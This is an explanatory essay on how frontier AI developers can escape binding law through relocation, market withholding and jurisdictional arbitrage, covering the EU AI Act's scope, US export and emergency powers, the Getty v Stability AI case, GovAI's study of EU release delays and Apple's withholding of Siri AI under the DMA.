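# How AI Developers Can Escape Binding Law: Relocation, Choice of Market and National-Security Exemptions

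## How a law reaches an AI developer

Companies that develop artificial intelligence train their models in a few places and sell them almost everywhere. States and the European Union make the laws that apply to these companies, and each has authority over one territory. A law therefore needs some link between the company and that territory: an office, an act or a customer there, or a person there who uses what the company's software produces. A company without the link that a law relies on has no obligations under that law.

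The link between a law and the company it governs matters most for frontier developers, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their product is software, so a customer in Lyon can use a model running in a Texas data centre without anything passing through a port where an official could stop it.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains all the possible links between a law and an AI developer. It distinguishes a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, from an AI system, which is a working product or tool with a model inside it. Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not that list.

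### Four points of attachment

The oldest link is establishment, which lets a state bind a company that has its seat or a branch on its territory. The state can enforce its law there by seizing property and summoning directors. The AI Act uses this link for deployers, meaning organisations and people who use an AI system under their own authority in their work. Under Article 2(1)(b), a Belgian hospital that runs an American diagnostic tool has duties because the hospital is in Belgium. The seat makes no difference for providers, who develop a system or model and market it under their own name. A French start-up that moved its head office to Dubai and kept selling in France would still be a provider under the Act.

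Most criminal, labour and copyright law applies on the basis of conduct, so the law of a place governs what people do there. An AI developer's most obvious conduct is training, but it has almost no bearing on whether the AI Act applies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Training a model, whether in Paris or Texas, does not by itself bring a company under the Act, though use inside the Union can. The definition of "putting into service" printed with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* includes a provider's supply of an AI system "for own use in the Union", but it covers systems and has no counterpart for models.

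Sale is the link that matters most to a frontier developer. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is. Placing on the market means making the product available there for the first time. Article 2(1) also covers importers, distributors and manufacturers who build an AI system into their own goods, but it mentions general-purpose models only in point (a). Most of the Act's duties on models therefore don't apply to a developer that never places its model on the EU market, alone or inside a product.

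The last link is where people use the output. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. The purpose is to prevent circumvention, according to Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, a law firm guide, sets the recital beside the article. The recital describes an EU company that hires a foreign contractor to do a job with a high-risk AI system. The contractor receives data lawfully collected in the EU, runs the system abroad and sends back the result. No one has sold or used the system in Europe, so without point (c) the Act would not cover the arrangement. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union, while the article requires only that it is used there. A foreign company whose results reach Europe against its wishes is therefore covered under the article's wording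 but arguably not under the recital's.

### Arbitrage, evasion and exit

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a business so that lighter rules apply to it, without changing the substance of what it does. The term came into law from finance, where arbitrage means trading on a difference in the price of the same thing between two markets. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes regulatory arbitrage as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, repeats a standard example from the tax scholar Victor Fleischer, in which a company whose business would be the same in either place incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although it would be better governed as a Delaware corporation.

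Pollman also describes a case closer to AI. Before the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms and conditions so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. Less strict privacy law then applied to those users.

A company can exploit differences between the laws of two places, which is called jurisdictional arbitrage, or between two legal labels in the same place, which is called categorical arbitrage. For example, the AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a company could gain by presenting a commercial tool as a research one.

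A company that practices regulatory arbitrage keeps its customers and stays within the letter of the law. A company that evades a law breaks a rule that applies to it and hopes to escape punishment. A company that exits gives up its customers in that market, as Google and Meta did when they left China because they would not accept some of its government's requirements. The legal theorist Leo Katz coined "avoision" for conduct that is hard to classify as either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion, and some uses of unreleased models fall into this category.

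Murray (2026) complains in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* that some writers use "regulatory arbitrage" for every kind of legal avoidance, which encourages the fatalist view that all regulation is futile. This is a fair complaint and a reason to keep the three terms distinct.

### The case for outside regulation

Many writers on AI governance hold that only outside regulation can bind frontier developers. They argue that the people who run and finance a company can loosen all of its internal constraints (its legal form, trustees, board powers, safety policies and terms of use) and that in a race they will. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, begins with the race that ChatGPT's launch set off in November 2022. Within a few months, Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic was raising money on a similar scale. *From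 Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a laboratory that spends on safety, so when one laboratory lowers its standards, the others have a market reason to follow. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, accordingly stresses the enduring importance of external regulation and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

Even if company promises are weak, law may not be stronger. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that countries also face a race to the bottom if they regulate without coordinating, as they did with labour standards under globalization. Developers can find ways to avoid the law, and a state may choose not to close them. States create some of these themselves, as the EU did when it excluded systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the AI Act. A government that wants its own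 developers to win has a motive to leave others open.

### The regulatory game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), explain how AI developers gain and lose ways to escape binding law. They describe a repeatable three-step game between governments and technology companies.

A government that decides to regulate starts with conduct on its own territory. Its police, courts and inspectors are there, it can deal with most harms at home, and enforcing a law abroad is expensive.

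The company then either adapts its product or moves the regulated activity to a laxer country while still hoping to serve the original customers. This move, which Lancieri and colleagues call "evasion", is arbitrage in the sense given above. Its difficulty depends on the product. A carmaker that moves its factory abroad must still bring cars through a port, where officials can seize them. Smuggling is profitable only for goods that are small, valuable and easy to hide, such as drugs. Digital services don't pass through ports, which is why online gambling reaches countries that forbid it.

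Google Books is a close parallel to AI training. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it won in court by pleading fair use, the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. European readers could use the service, and the scanning might have infringed European copyright if it had taken place in Europe, but European copyright law does not cover copying done elsewhere. Training a language model in the United States and offering it in Europe follows the same pattern.

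In the last step, the government either tolerates the loss or extends its law to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities have extended theirs to foreign cartels, and now prosecute an agreement that raises prices at home wherever the parties made it. When a US federal appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in a European data centre, Congress responded with the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever the server is.

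The game between government and companies has four possible outcomes. The government may leave the technology unregulated because it sees little harm or expects enforcement to cost too much. If it does regulate, companies may comply or withdraw. Some may also comply while others get around the rule and the government tolerates it. Lancieri and colleagues think such arbitrage is fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because companies expect the government to extend its reach if they try it.

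A second version of the game adds other countries, and the picture gets worse for the regulator. A company can now share its savings with a host country, in jobs and exports, and so encourage that country to keep its rules light. Ireland's low taxes and light regulation within the EU are the example, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with incentives of their own. The outcome depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making separate versions of a product:

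- Several national regimes live side by side, as in consumer protection.
- Governments harmonise their rules because the differences cost everyone too much, as they partly did with merger review.
- One large market's strict rule spreads because companies prefer a single product. This is the "Brussels effect", a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Apple put USB-C ports on its iPhones worldwide after the EU required them.
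- Each country insists on its own rules whatever the cost, and the market splits.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect AI regulation to be mostly split between countries, with bursts of cooperation among friendly ones, because governments treat the technology as a matter of national power. They cite the January 2025 US executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they suggest the order may be an invitation to companies to shift operations to the United States.

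The AI Act was written from the start to apply to AI that is sold in the EU or whose output is used there. It may still leave a gap. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU. This uncertainty gives developers a reason to train elsewhere.

The game leaves out two possibilities that matter for AI. A company could break the law without relocating, and a frontier developer may get much of a model's value by using it internally instead of selling it.

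### A worked comparison

A developer can also choose to break the law, and an invented example shows how this option competes with the others. A developer trains and sells its models in the same country, which passes a rule on the safety testing of any model that a company both trains and sells on its territory. All figures are invented and are in millions of euros a year.

Suppose a developer earns 400 a year from a country's customers and complying with the country's law costs 60 a year. Moving the training operation abroad would cost 750 once, or 150 a year over five years. The fine for a breach is 900, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance in any year of detecting a breach and enforcing the fine, so the expected penalty is 180 a year. The developer complies because that leaves it 340 a year, compared with 250 if it moves, an average of 220 if it breaks the law, and nothing if it withholds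 the product.

The table shows what it keeps under each choice as the figures change.

| Situation | Comply | Withhold | Move | Break the law | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 340 | 0 | 250 | 220 | Comply |
| Profit from the country is only 40 | −20 | 0 | −110 | −140 | Withhold |
| Compliance costs 250 | 150 | 0 | 250 | 220 | Move |
| Compliance costs 250, and the rule now covers every model sold there, wherever trained | 150 | 0 | 0 | 220 | Break the law |
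| The same, with a 30 percent chance of the fine | 150 | 0 | 0 | 130 | Comply |

The developer picks the cheapest of complying, moving and the expected penalty, and withholds the product if even the cheapest exceeds its profit from the market. Extending the rule to all sales makes moving more expensive than complying, because a developer that moves must then pay for both. The extension doesn't change the expected penalty. In the fourth row, it leads the developer to break the law instead of moving, and complying becomes the cheaper choice only when the chance of the fine exceeds about 28 percent.

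Moving has drawbacks for real companies that the table omits. Pollman points out that a firm seen to dodge the rules can lose public approval, and that a country's laws come with its investors and skilled workers, so a firm cannot pick one law and leave the rest. However, a developer that already trains abroad does not have to move to escape a rule on local training. It keeps the full 400 by staying where it is, as would an American laboratory facing a European rule of that kind.

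The chance of a fine is also the figure a government can change with the least public notice, through the regulator's budget and willingness to bring cases. In the starting case, cutting that chance from 20 to 5 percent lowers the expected penalty to 45, less than the 60 that compliance costs, so the developer does better to ignore the rule even though no legislature has changed it.

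## Moving the company or its computers to another country

A developer can try to escape a law by moving its seat, its staff and chips, or a single activity, such as training a model, to another country. Moving staff and chips costs far more than the other two. A new seat costs mostly lawyers' fees, and training abroad may require only a contract with a foreign data centre. No frontier developer has yet tried to move its whole operation out of its home country.

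### What each move leaves behind

Moving the headquarters changes which state's company law governs the directors and may lower the tax bill, but it does little else. The EU AI Act covers a provider wherever it is based. An American office must still obey American labour law after its parent company moves to Switzerland. Export controls, the rules by which a state forbids or licenses the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners, apply to the item as well as to its owner. The tax saving is also uncertain, because US tax law treats an American company's new foreign parent as American if the old shareholders keep at least 80 percent of it and the group does little business in the new country.

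Moving staff and chips frees a company from many more laws. The home state's labour rules, its rules on what may happen inside a laboratory or data centre, and its inspectors' right to enter all stop at the border. The state also loses access to most of the property it could seize to collect a fine. Laws that apply to any company selling in the country still bind it, because its customers haven't moved. American export rules also continue to cover American chips abroad, so a company that takes them to one country may need a licence to send them on to another.

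A company that moves one activity abroad escapes only the laws that apply to that activity because of where it happens. The move can save a lot of money if one of those laws is expensive to comply with. Copyright is the obvious candidate, because developers train models on huge numbers of other people's works.

### Training abroad and copyright

A company can avoid a copyright claim at home by training its models abroad, as the British case *Getty Images v Stability AI* shows. Stability AI is the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued it in the High Court, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's pictures to train the model. Under British copyright law, copying infringes only if it takes place in the United Kingdom. Getty dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025 because it accepted that it had no evidence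 that the training had happened there. The court therefore never decided whether training on unlicensed pictures breaks British law.

Getty also relied on Britain's ban on importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article, since people in Britain could download it. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an article could be intangible, as software is, but rejected the claim because the model does not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. A week after her judgment, however, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of nine German songs whose lyrics they had memorised. If that reasoning prevails, training abroad protects a developer less, because a copy of the work comes into the country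 with the model.

The EU tried to deal with the problem in the AI Act by requiring model providers to have a copyright policy, which must cover copyright holders' right to opt out of automated copying for data analysis. Recital 106 states that this duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from lower copyright standards elsewhere.

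A recital can guide the reading of an article but cannot create a duty by itself, and the article requires only a policy. An author whose book a developer copied in Texas gains no new claim for damages. The European Commission can fine a provider without an adequate policy up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Authors' protection therefore depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "policy" and whether it brings cases. Training abroad still protects a developer from lawsuits by copyright holders in Europe but no longer frees it entirely from European copyright rules.

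### The argument that American developers cannot leave

Most frontier developers are American, so whether they could move everything depends largely on the US government. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop them with powers he already has, and probably would.

According to the essay, a company that wants to escape the American government's control can't keep renting computers from American cloud providers, because the government could order those providers to cut it off. The company has to move abroad with its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model.

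Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell it. The president can change the list of controlled items without Congress's approval, and the government has already used these rules to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American products.

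The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers money and other assets. Once the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can freeze assets and block any transaction in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A company can hardly move abroad without such a transaction, since it will need a lease, a bank or a data centre there, so the Act would apply even if the company left its chips behind. Redwood Research thinks the government could also use the Act to block the transfer of model weights. Violating either set of rules is a crime that can lead to prison.

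A secret move is close to impossible. A frontier developer would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. It would also have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff. Any bank, shipping company or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law as well.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again. Redwood Research expects that it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply most of the data centres that frontier developers use, and almost all of their AI data centres are in the United States. Buying new chips would be hard too, because chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, and the US government could threaten to cut off any manufacturer that supplied the company. It used this approach against Huawei in 2020, when it extended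 its export controls to chips made abroad with American technology, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The company would also lose American investors and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States.

The last step concerns whether the US government would be willing to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described American dominance in AI as a national security imperative, and the Biden administration had also opposed offshoring the technology. Redwood Research expects the departure of a frontier developer to cause an uproar that would push the president to act. Moving to a friendly country would not protect the developer, because the United States has pressed allies before, for example by using sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

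Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to leave as a way of preventing regulation. It adds that stopping a company from leaving is much easier than nationalising it, which would probably need Congress's approval.

### How well the argument holds up

The part about chips is the strongest. One published reply correctly pointed out that over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters little compared with where manufacturers make the next ones and where companies install them, and that most manufacturing already takes place outside the United States. But the Huawei case shows that Washington can stop a foreign factory from supplying a customer as long as the factory needs American tools. The reply would become much stronger if someone built a competitive supply chain without those tools.

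Another reply was that a developer could move to Europe and keep using American data centres. It could, but only its headquarters would move, and the American government could still switch off its computers. The essay acknowledges that it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is, and that it relied instead on where the large cloud companies have built and plan to build data centres.

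The legal argument about emergency powers is less secure than the essay suggests. Redwood Research answers one objection, the court ruling against President Trump's tariffs, by noting that tariffs are taxes, while a ban on transactions is the kind of restriction the Act was made for. But the essay does not discuss the Act's exemption for "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information too. The exemption doesn't cover material under certain export controls, so the government could try to put the weights under such a control first, but a court might then have to decide the matter while the company was preparing to move.

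One reply to the essay was that model weights currently face no export restriction, whatever the essay assumes about intellectual property. The Biden administration did control the weights of the most advanced closed models in a rule of January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. However, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, and Anthropic complied. An administration that applies export controls to foreigners' use of a model is unlikely to let the model itself leave the country. Britain asked for an exemption, and Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that Washington's answer was "zero chance". This supports the essay's claim about allies.

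People who doubted that the US government would stop an AI company from moving to Canada most often pointed out that it lets Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Redwood Research gives three reasons why the government might treat the two cases differently. Chip sales bring profits, jobs and taxes to the United States, while a departing developer takes them away. Selling chips can make other countries depend on American technology. And the government can stop future sales if AI becomes more important, but it would struggle to bring back a company that has left. The third reason is weaker because chips already delivered to China don't come back either. The other two are convincing, and they suggest that a president who allows chip exports could still stop a developer from leaving.

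Slow offshoring is harder to rule out. A developer could hire new staff abroad and put each new data centre in a foreign country, without any single step causing an uproar. American companies are already building data centres in the Middle East with the government's support. Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a substantial backlash, and notes that the Biden administration required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States. But the government has since rescinded that rule, and the essay's argument that the government would have the political will to intervene rests largely on the shock of a sudden exit. Slow offshoring is still limited because the foreign data centres also run on chips that American rules cover. A developer could become less dependent on the American government over ten years this way, but only if the government tolerated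 it throughout.

Money also ties developers to the United States. One reply to the essay, citing the data company Crunchbase, put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than that European total, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it raised another $26 billion privately from AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All but TSMC are American, and the group includes suppliers of the chips and cloud computing that a departing developer would have to replace.

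If Redwood Research is right, the American government can keep its developers subject to whatever law it chooses. That doesn't make American law strict, and it gives no power to California or the EU. It also depends on the president's discretion, and he can use the same powers against a developer for reasons unrelated to safety.

### What happened when companies threatened to leave

The best-known threat to leave came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He worried that the draft might class OpenAI's models as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September the company announced an office in Dublin. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the threat as one case of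 companies and governments using the idea of an AI race to argue for dismantling rules.

Altman was talking about giving up OpenAI's European customers and the revenue they brought in, since its headquarters were already outside the EU. Relocating would not have helped it. The final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties rather than classing them all as high-risk. It's hard to tell how much his remark contributed, because France, Germany and Italy also pressed for lighter rules on these models.

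In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it applied to companies doing business in California wherever they were based, so a developer could not avoid it by moving out. He added that the industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law and that it had not come true.

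Wiener was right about the incentive, since a developer that kept its Californian customers would gain nothing from moving its office to Texas. A state can apply its laws to products sold there even when nearly all of the regulated conduct takes place elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a Californian law on the living space of pigs. The law covered all pork sold in the state, although farmers raise most of the animals in other states.

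Governor Gavin Newsom nevertheless vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it targeted large models regardless of how risky their uses were. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic had supported the bill, and neither it nor OpenAI left San Francisco. The law is mild, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so this shows only that the two companies didn't leave over small costs.

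### Invitations from Britain and Austria

In 2026 British officials tried to persuade Anthropic to expand in Britain after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a company from certain government work. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its AI for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* describes plans that ranged from a larger London office to a listing of Anthropic's shares in both Britain and the US. Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain at the time. None of these plans would have taken the company out of American jurisdiction, and in November its shares began trading on Nasdaq in New York.

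Austria went further after the June order on Anthropic's models. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that the EU explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" within its borders. He offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He also wanted the headquarters to move from California, according to the Austrian newspaper Kronen Zeitung's *Pröll forciert Ansiedelung eines KI-Giganten in EU*. He did not explain how this could happen and conceded that people would doubt it was possible, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026).

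The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* rightly called Austria's proposal unrealistic, given Anthropic's patriotism and the risk of retaliation by the Trump administration. It also noted that American developers need European revenue to pay for training and data centres, which gives Europe some bargaining power.

A larger problem is that the proposal mainly concerned the headquarters. Washington had restricted access to models that an American company had built in the United States, and a head office in Vienna would not have changed where the weights and chips were. To put the models out of Washington's reach, Anthropic would have had to export the weights, with permission from the administration that had just barred foreigners from using the models. The move would also have been unusual as regulatory arbitrage, because Pröll was offering protection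 from a government's orders in a place with stricter civilian law.

Nothing seems to have come of the proposal. The United States lifted the restrictions in early July, after a little over two weeks. dpa-AFX's *Nach US-Blockade* (2026) reported a few days later that the Commission would prepare emergency measures by the end of the year in case another country again cut off access to AI with dangerous cyber capabilities. The plan also included a secure platform for testing advanced models and a guide for institutions seeking access to them. Virkkunen spoke of building European capabilities, and the report mentions no plan to host Anthropic.

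At the end of July the Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for AI. Dow Jones Newswires' *EU startet Ausschreibungen zum Bau von KI-Gigafactories* (2026) puts the budget at more than €30 billion, at least €20 billion of it from private investors. The whole programme is worth less than a third of what Anthropic raised in November. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and they must start operating within 18 months of signing. A developer that moved to the EU in 2026 would have found few places to put its work.

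### Ships and factories

Relocation has gone furthest in the shipping industry. A merchant ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country's law governs much of what happens on board, including safety and the crew's working conditions. Some countries run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships and charge low fees and taxes. Critics call their flags "flags of convenience". According to UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, more than 70 percent of the world's shipping capacity is registered outside the owner's country, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register a little under half of the world's capacity. The company that runs Liberia's registry operates from Virginia. A ship can change its flag without changing its owner, crew or route.

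In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain dangerous ones, whatever flag they flew. The AI Act similarly imposes duties on any model that a company sells in the EU, wherever the company is based.

Shipping closely resembles AI training when the law depends on where copying takes place, because shipowners and AI developers can both choose the governing law cheaply and keep the same customers, and Stability AI did not have to move to do this. Shipping is a poor guide to whether a whole frontier developer will leave, because a shipowner can change flags with some paperwork and no government controls the supply of ships as the US government controls the supply of advanced chips.

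Factories are a closer comparison for data centres, since both are expensive and hard to move. Economists have long tested the "pollution haven" idea, that strict environmental rules drive industry to countries with lax ones. Abiri relies on a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that regulation can encourage cleaner technology. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. The review doesn't establish that, because finding that regulation does little harm to competitiveness doesn't show that it attracts investment.

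Some of the studies found larger effects. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that American multinationals affected by the Clean Air Act amendments increased their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent, without especially favouring poor countries. They kept their American headquarters while producing more abroad, as an AI developer would if it moved offshore slowly.

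Moves within one country can be larger. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone 2002) compared American counties that faced strict rules under the same Act with counties that did not. Between 1972 and 1987, the strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs may have moved to less regulated counties, so the figure may overstate the national loss. The comparison suggests that an American state that regulates what happens inside data centres risks losing more business to neighbouring states than the federal government risks losing to foreign countries.

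The pollution studies may be a poor guide to AI for two reasons. First, foreign factories have to ship their goods, so distance protects producers in the regulating country, but an AI developer can serve a model from another continent at almost no extra cost. Second, the studies mostly measure rules that raised production costs modestly. A law that made developers publish safety documents, as SB 53 does, would also raise costs modestly, and the evidence suggests that few developers would move because of it. A law that stopped a developer from training its next model for a year would cost it far more, and no pollution study shows how companies respond to such a rule.

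## Choosing which countries get a product

A developer can escape a country's product rules by not selling there, even if it doesn't move its staff or computers. An American company that sells its models everywhere except Europe avoids most of the EU AI Act's duties for those models. Blocking a country is technically easy. A website can turn away visitors by the apparent location of their internet connection, and an app store can hide an app from accounts registered in a particular country.

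A developer that keeps a product out of a country loses the revenue from customers there, and even a delay can be expensive. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, argues that laboratories have only a few months after a release to recover a model's cost before competitors catch up and margins shrink (quoted in Willison 2026). If that window lasts six months, a ten-week delay in one region uses up almost two fifths of it. Ball also points out that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world. He was writing about US government limits on American models, but a developer that chooses to leave out Europe also has fewer customers to pay for its data centres.

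A company seldom has to give up a whole market, though, because it can release a model late, hold back one feature, or exclude some countries in its licence.

### How often Europe gets models late or not at all

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026 in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The researchers compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the United States, recorded which releases arrived later or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

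The researchers found that 11 percent of releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the EU figure as "at least" 11 percent, which is sensible because the data would miss any delay that left no public trace. The total of 68 cases seems to count a release twice if it was late or missing in both markets, since 11 and 7 percent of 375 releases come to about 41 and 26. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, and three fall into neither group.

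Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. The most advanced models mostly arrived on time. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, though European programmers could build on the model as soon as Americans could.

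Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially when applied to training on personal data. In an early example from 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then reopened it with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for opting out of training. GovAI also found that models handling images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models.

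Britain kept the EU's data protection law almost unchanged when it left, so the difference between 11 and 7 percent can't come from the text of the law. GovAI thinks it probably comes from the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slow guidance on how the law applies to language models. That is plausible, especially because a company with purely commercial motives should be keener to launch in the EU, the larger market. However, the EU's 24 official languages could instead explain some of the late releases.

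The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Its duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Delays also became rarer, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. The researchers cautioned that enforcing the Act could still create barriers later (Figueiredo 2026).

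### What the GovAI figures leave open

The study can't establish causes with much confidence because the researchers had to infer them from public sources, many of which are the companies' own explanations. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that also had other causes. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) lists six kinds of reason why organisations abandon AI systems, including regulation, limited resources and changing organisational priorities. Several can apply at once, and outsiders are badly placed to judge which was the main one. GovAI also notes that the study received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

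The 11 percent figure combines late releases with releases that never happened. A company that never releases a model in Europe avoids the EU's product rules for good, but one that releases it ten weeks late is subject to them from then on and has usually spent the delay working out how to comply. Such a delay might be evidence that the law works. OpenAI's changes in Italy, for example, resulted from a suspension that would look like a pure loss in a table of delays.

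The figure also counts flagship models and minor variants equally, and it doesn't measure how many people went without each release. The sample covers four American companies and leaves out Chinese and European developers, as well as products built on other companies' models. Because the United States is the baseline, the figure also misses models that developers delayed everywhere for legal reasons or never released.

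John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to consider the risk of delay when they design AI rules, according to Markeviciute. This is reasonable, but the study measures only how much the rules reduced access, not what Europeans gained in privacy.

### Apple and Siri AI

The best-known case of 2026 involved Apple, which was not in the study. On 8 June Apple announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can use what is on the screen and in a person's messages, emails and photos. The same day, it said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that people in the EU would get the assistant on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone.

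Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest technology platforms, called gatekeepers, to give competitors access on equal terms. If Siri can read messages and act inside other apps on an iPhone, Apple must let rival assistants such as ChatGPT do the same.

According to Apple, European regulators interpret this so broadly that any assistant would get almost unlimited access to a user's device and could send messages and make purchases without the user's continuing control. Apple says it proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same features, and offered to introduce it gradually over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale. The European Commission rejected this plan and, Apple says, all of the company's other proposals.

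The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because the DMA does not prohibit new products, The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU* reports. He said Apple had failed to develop a way of opening the system that met European privacy and security standards, and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. His reason for refusing, transcribed in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, was that no other assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users during that time.

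The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Apple wanted to launch first and open the system later, and the Commission wanted both at once. Regnier is right that the law didn't forbid Siri AI. Apple chose to keep the product out of Europe rather than immediately meet the condition the law attached.

The DMA obligations cover Apple's iPhone and iPad operating systems, among other services, but not the Mac's. Apple withheld Siri AI from the devices the law covers and from the watch that depends on one of them, which supports its claim that the law was the reason. The Mac exception gives less support to its claim about danger. As Pixel Envy points out, the Mac is a fairly open system on which people already run software from many other companies, and Apple was willing to launch Siri AI there. Apple could reply that a phone holds more private information, but that is an argument about how much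 access to give, which Apple was negotiating with the Commission.

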